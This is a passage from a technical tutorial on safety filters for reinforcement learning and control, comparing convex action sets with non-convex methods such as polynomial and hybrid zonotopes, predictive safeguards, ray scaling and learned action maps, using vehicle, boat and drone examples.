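That comparison was with an action space that contained unsafe or forbidden actions, so it supports removing useless actions but doesn't establish that removing safe ones helps. The early walker trials with a smaller zonotope come closer to testing this, but the policy in those trials also had fewer coefficients to choose.

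Closing one way round an obstacle could plausibly help policies that draw their actions from a single bell curve, as many do. If passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, a bell curve covering both is centred on the obstacle. A set that permits only one side removes this conflict.

Convex sets can also save computing time while the machine is running. Zhu (2026), in *Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics*, uses them to choose a power grid's next operating point with a single quadratic programme and to make sure the grid's devices can reach that point in time. All 160 tested transitions respected the grid's limits, and the median times for a complete decision were 3.45 and 8.79 milliseconds. These figures don't measure how much flexibility is lost by using convex sets.

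Computing the convex set can be slow. In Liu and Paolone's experiments, the convex method took longer than the non-convex one on every network, and about eleven times as long on the largest, partly because it needs many extra variables. Once the set is computed, the operator of the main grid can include it in its own planning without adding non-convex constraints.

### Is convexity a mild assumption?

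The word "mild" is reasonable for the comparison that Markgraf and colleagues make. Both training arrangements use the same safe sets, so neither gains an advantage from the actions those sets leave out.

Convex sets suit many tasks in which a machine must stay near a resting point, such as balancing a pendulum or holding a drone in the air. For linear systems with convex limits, convexity excludes no safe actions. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives a result for nonlinear systems. Suppose V is a Lyapunov function for the controller, so that the controller lowers V everywhere except at the goal, and the safe state set consists of all states with V ≤ c. Then the safeguard never has to intervene, and the system reaches the goal from every state in the set. If V is quadratic, this set is an ellipsoid, which is convex.

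The same paper shows that a safeguard can create a stable unwanted resting point even when the safe state set is convex. This can happen where the controller, steering toward the goal, would drive the state straight out through the boundary. Designers therefore have to choose a set that suits the controller as well as the safety limits.

The restriction is more than mild when the vehicle has to get round an obstacle. A convex set of safe actions can let the vehicle past the disc's centre on one side at most, because the line segment between a move past the left and a move past the right crosses the disc or the area behind it. Giving up the right-hand side doesn't hinder the vehicle on its way to (3, 0), but the front set gives up both sides and can leave the vehicle stopped in front of the disc.

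## Recovering discarded safe actions

Several methods recover safe actions that a convex set leaves out. Those that need the least extra computation still use convex sets but choose them better. The others drop the convex set and lose some of the speed or continuity that made it attractive.

### A new set at every step

A safeguard that redraws its convex set at every step can fit the set to a planned route. Suppose a planner wants the vehicle's next move to be (0.5, 0.8), which passes the disc on the left. The safeguard finds the point on the disc nearest to this path and draws the tangent there. The actions on the vehicle's side of the tangent are those in the square with

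u₁ ≤ 0.328 + 0.625u₂

This set contains (0, 0) and no point inside the disc, so it is safe for the same reason as the front set. It keeps 75 percent of the safe area, compared with 57 percent for the side set, and leaves the planned move unchanged.

The same construction works for any safe action, because its path and the disc are convex sets that don't overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such sets. So the safeguard can allow any single safe action, but convexity prevents it from allowing certain actions together, such as one that passes the disc on the left and one that passes it on the right.

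This requires one nearest-point calculation per obstacle, and the result depends on the quality of the route. Robbins, Siefert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed-Integer MPC-Based Motion Planning Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Tight Relaxations* that planners which improve a route locally, for example through a series of convex approximations, may miss the best route when there are obstacles. If the first route passes an obstacle on the wrong side, the safeguard draws every new set around that route, so the vehicle stays on that side.

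### Several sets and a stored choice

A safeguard can also keep several convex sets. It projects the proposed action onto each set and executes the projection closest to the proposal, which is the nearest action in the union of the sets. The union of the left and right side sets covers 97 percent of the vehicle's safe actions, and adding the front set raises this to 99.5 percent. The rest lie in two slivers between the front set's straight edge and the disc's curved edge.

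The union is not convex, so the proposal (1, 0) again has two nearest safe actions, and slight noise can send the vehicle from side to side. To prevent this, the safeguard can keep the side it used last until the other side requires a change smaller by some margin, such as 0.1. For a proposal (1, y) close to the tie, the left set requires a change of 0.5 − 0.87y and the right set a change of 0.5 + 0.87y. If the safeguard last used the left, it therefore switches only when y falls below about −0.058. Until then, the proposals (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) become (0.754, 0.436) and (0.746, 0.431), which are 0.01 apart, whereas without the margin they would be 0.87 apart.

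Engineers call this kind of rule hysteresis. The output still jumps when the safeguard switches, but noise smaller than the margin can't make the safeguard switch back and forth. The margin also keeps the change from being more than 0.1 larger than necessary. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018) describes a similar trade-off for a safety controller that switches on and off at two thresholds. The gap between the thresholds sets how fast the controller switches at the safety limit, and if the gap is very wide, the controller drives the system back to a resting point after each intervention.

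Under this rule, the safeguard stores the side the vehicle chose last, so the same state and proposal (1, 0) can now lead to different actions. A critic given only the state and the proposal can't predict which action will follow, so the engineer should add the stored side to its inputs during training.

Memory also overcomes a limit of continuous safe controllers, which cannot bring a vehicle to its goal from every starting point around a bounded obstacle. Matias and Silvestre (2025), in *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees*, enclose the obstacle in a polytope and store which face is active. The controller keeps the vehicle on the outer side of that face's plane and steers it toward a temporary target on the plane. This target lies well outside the next face's plane. The controller switches to the next face once the vehicle is farther outside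 that face's plane than the current one's by a set margin. Each new face points in a direction closer to that of the face on the goal's side, so no face can become active twice and the vehicle cannot circle endlessly.

Matias and Silvestre prove that the vehicle reaches its goal from every safe start when there is one obstacle and the actions can push the state in every direction.

The number of combinations of faces grows quickly with the number of obstacles, and each combination needs its own projection. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) writes the choice among pieces as one large optimisation problem, then notes that picking a single piece for each constraint gives the same safety guarantee with less computation. This choice may change the proposal more than necessary, because another combination of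 pieces could contain an action closer to the proposal.

### Projecting onto the non-convex set itself

The safeguard by Kochdumper and colleagues computes where every possible action would take the system, works out which actions are safe, and projects the proposed action onto the safe set. This avoids listing convex sets by hand.

The first step uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope adds up generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can have curved edges and dents. In the example with the two-faced obstacle, the coefficients α₁ and α₂ stand for the action, with u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. After one second the state is

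x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂

where β, between −1 and 1, covers the noise and the approximation error. Because α appears in both the action and the state, the formula shows directly which actions lead to which states.

Next, the safeguard inserts these expressions into the faces of the obstacle. The state is beyond the second face if x₁ + 4x₂ is at most 8, and this must hold for the worst β, which gives

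2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

The first face gives a similar inequality, and a safe action needs to satisfy only one of the two. With several obstacles or several possible collision times, the action must satisfy at least one inequality for each obstacle at each time.

The last step is the projection. Each inequality gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1 for each obstacle and moment. The solver minimizes the change to the action while also choosing the best faces, which makes this a mixed-integer problem. In the example, it changes the unsafe action (−0.35, 1) to about (−0.5, 1.2), which takes the state past the second face.

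Mixed-integer problems are NP-hard in general, so Kochdumper and colleagues offer several ways to reduce computation time. They can enclose each polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope, which turns the curved regions into polytopes. They can also merge similar constraints. Both steps exclude some safe actions but never admit an unsafe one. They also suggest replacing a non-convex safe region with its largest convex subset, which removes the need for the 0-or-1 variables.

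They report these average times for the projection:

| Task | Type of problem | Average time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real racecar, one obstacle | mixed-integer, simplified | 0.14 s | reached the goal; crashed without the safeguard |
| 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios | mixed-integer, simplified | 0.043 s | no collisions, compared with 10 without the safeguard |
| Simulated two-rotor drone | nonlinear, no 0-or-1 variables | 0.004 s | stayed in the safe region |

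The drone's projection was the fastest mainly because its safe region is convex. In the traffic scenarios, the cars reached their goals in 96.25 percent of cases with the safeguard and 95.35 percent without it. Merging constraints cut the average time to 0.035 seconds and lowered the success rate to 96.20 percent.

In another test, a simulated drone flew through 100 tunnels filled with boxes. The average correction was 1.13 metres per second, compared with 1.22 for an earlier safeguard that looked for safe actions by random sampling. These tests show that the projection can be fast enough for some machines, but none of them compared the method with a convex set on the same task, so we can't tell from them how much the extra actions help.

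The basic guarantee covers only the period the safeguard predicts, which was between half a second and three seconds in these tests. To extend it indefinitely, the safeguard can require every plan to end in a safe stop. It also has to allow for its own computing time by predicting where the system could be when the solver finishes. If the solver takes too long, the system follows the last safe plan or performs an emergency manoeuvre.

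### Hybrid zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes describe curved sets well, but a set in separate pieces needs something else. A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some of the coefficients can only be −1 or 1. For the boat near the quay, the safe headings in degrees are

90 + 75b + 15β, with b equal to −1 or 1 and β between −1 and 1

Setting b = −1 gives the headings from 0 to 30, and b = 1 gives those from 150 to 180. Hybrid zonotopes can represent any finite union of bounded polytopes. *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) notes that their linear maps, Minkowski sums and intersections have explicit formulas. Engineers can therefore use hybrid zonotopes in reachability computations much as they use ordinary zonotopes.

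Optimisation is still the hard part. Solvers usually rely on branch and bound. They first let each two-valued coefficient take any value between the two, which gives a convex problem and a lower bound on the objective. Then they fix the coefficients one by one and discard any branch whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. The method works best when the relaxed set is as small as possible, because the bounds are then more accurate. Robbins and colleagues prove that for certain hybrid zonotopes the relaxed set is the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the original.

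One solver uses this property to plan a vehicle's next 15 steps among obstacles. On five simulated maps, it averaged between 0.01 and 0.15 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi, using a standard description of the free space, took between 0.18 and 4.16 seconds on four of the maps and exceeded a 60-second limit on the fifth.

Replanning five times a second on an embedded computer, the new solver ran out of time in 8 of 49 steps on one map and 11 of 39 on another. The resulting routes were at most 3 percent worse than the best ones. However, the planner checks for obstacles only at the time steps, so its routes cut through the corners of obstacles unless the engineer enlarges the obstacles. It also penalizes collisions heavily instead of forbidding them. A safeguard would have to forbid collisions strictly, including between time steps.

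*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) combines the two kinds of zonotope, so one set can have both curved edges and separate pieces. *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) replaces the exhaustive search with a heuristic.

### Searching for a safe plan

A predictive safeguard doesn't compute a safe action set at all. At each step, it looks for a whole plan of N actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal u:

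minimise ‖u₀ − u‖² over u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

The safeguard searches for a plan in which every predicted state respects the safety limits, every action lies in U, and the last state lies in a small control invariant set, called the terminal set. The machine carries out the plan's first action, u₀, and the safeguard then searches again. Schoellig and colleagues say that the existence of such a plan defines the safe set implicitly.

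If the model is exact, the safeguard can always find a plan at the next step. It can drop the first action from the old plan and add one at the end that keeps the system in the terminal set.

This method can recover safe actions that are lost when the safe state set is too small. For example, the object described earlier must keep its position within |p| ≤ 5. Its hexagon of safe states was |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, |p + v| ≤ 1, so a safeguard that uses this hexagon confines the object to a fifth of the allowed positions. A predictive safeguard can use a much simpler terminal set that consists of all allowed positions with zero velocity. The object can stop within four steps from any state in the largest control invariant set. Plans of five steps, one for the proposed action and four for braking, therefore recover every safe action.

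When a linear system's limits and terminal set are described by linear inequalities, the search is a quadratic programme, which *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out in full. The permitted first actions then form a convex set, and the nearest one is unique. Nonlinear dynamics or obstacles generally make the search non-convex. Matias and Silvestre tried a mixed-integer version that planned 20 steps ahead around one obstacle. It never got stuck, but each plan took about 0.2 seconds to compute, twice the time between decisions.

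Model predictive shielding takes less computation because it only simulates a fixed backup controller. If the backup can bring the machine to safety after the proposed action, the machine carries out that action. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this method and related ones judge an action by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not by whether the policy itself could safely continue. As a result, a car whose only backup is braking would have to slow down before an obstacle it could easily steer around.

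*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) finds plans by sampling and stores the last safe one. If the machine relies on braking, the plan must cover its full stopping time. For the car at 100 miles per hour, that is 5.6 seconds, or 56 actions at ten decisions per second.

### Scaling actions back along rays

Another way to use a non-convex set is to shorten an unsafe action until it is safe, without changing its direction. This requires only that the set be star-shaped about some centre. The vehicle's safe actions are star-shaped about (0, 0), and would remain so with any number of obstacles of any shape. The safeguard finds where the ray from the centre through the action first meets each obstacle and takes the shortest of these distances, so the computation grows linearly with the number of obstacles.

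*X-Safe* (2026) uses a related method for robot arms. It computes a polytope of safe joint positions and scales the arm's proposed movement along the ray from its current position. Because the current position is the centre of the scaling, a proposal to stay still remains unchanged, unlike with the ray mask, which scales around the front set's centre.

For the vehicle, shortening gives exactly one output for each proposal, but the permitted length jumps from 0.69 to 1.15 at the tangent lines. The proposal (1, 0.57) lies just inside the wedge and is shortened to (0.56, 0.32), while (1, 0.58) is safe and is left unchanged. A change of 0.01 in the proposal therefore moves the output by 0.52.

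The engineer can remove this jump by making the permitted length rise steadily from 0.69 to the edge of the square between 30 and 40 degrees on either side. This makes the output continuous but excludes 2.3 percent of the safe area. The safeguard can be continuous even though the set is non-convex because it doesn't have to output the nearest safe action.

Shortening the proposed action doesn't help a policy that keeps heading for the obstacle. As with the front set, (1, 0) becomes (0.4, 0) and the vehicle stops at the disc. The safe actions on either side are available, but the policy has to learn to choose them. The gradient is also less reliable than with a convex set, because Walter and colleagues' proof that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank assumes convexity.

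### Learning a map onto the safe actions

When the safe set has no convenient shape, a neural network can learn to produce safe actions. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023) trains a network that takes the state and a list of numbers z from a bounded set and returns an action. During training, a separate test identifies which actions are allowed. The aim is for the network to produce every allowed action, and no others, as z varies.

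*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) then trains a second network, the policy, to choose the best z for the task. The generator mask works the same way, except that its map is an exact formula for a zonotope. A learned map can cover much more complicated sets.

Only a perfect map guarantees safe actions, and for some sets no continuous map can be perfect. Suppose a continuous network turns a number z between −1 and 1 into a heading for the boat. If it can produce both 15 degrees and 165 degrees, it must also produce every heading in between, including 90 degrees, which steers the boat straight into the quay. To avoid that, the map needs a discrete choice between the two intervals, like b in the hybrid zonotope.

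Safety therefore has to come from something other than training. The simplest solution is to test each action before the machine carries it out and use a known safe action if it fails. This test needs the same model of the system as any other safeguard, but actions from a well-trained map will rarely fail it.

Alternatively, the engineer can verify the network in advance. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes the exact set of outputs a network can produce from a given input set, measures any overlap with an unsafe set, and trains the network to remove that overlap. The input set and the unsafe set can both be non-convex. For a learned action map, the input set would have to include every state and every z that could occur in operation, and the engineer would have to specify the unsafe actions for each state.

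### Choosing a method

An engineer can first check whether the dynamics are linear and the limits convex. If they are, the safe action set is already convex, and none of these methods can add to it as long as the safe state set is the largest possible. If a simpler safe state set is used instead, as with the hexagon, a predictive safeguard will add safe actions, but extra action sets won't.

For other systems, an engineer can check in simulation whether the discarded safe actions matter by comparing the best policy restricted to one convex set with the best policy restricted to the non-convex set. The solver can be slow, because the simulation doesn't have to run in real time. For the goal at (3, 0), one side set is enough, because the best policy is as fast with it as with the non-convex set. One convex set per step is also enough if a planner has already found a good route.

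If the vehicle must sometimes pass on the left and sometimes on the right, it needs a safe set for each side and a rule for switching between them. This is practical as long as the safeguard can project onto every set within one time step. While a policy is still learning, scaling along rays is an alternative that takes little computation, provided the policy can learn to steer around obstacles itself.

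A non-convex solver is worth its computing time if simulation shows a clear gain and there are too many convex pieces to list, or if curved dynamics make each piece small. Its slowest run has to finish before the next action is due, unless a stored safe plan can cover the delay. The mixed-integer planner that Matias and Silvestre tried is too slow for this even on average. In the traffic scenarios of Kochdumper and colleagues, the car replanned every 0.4 seconds and the projection took about a tenth of that time.
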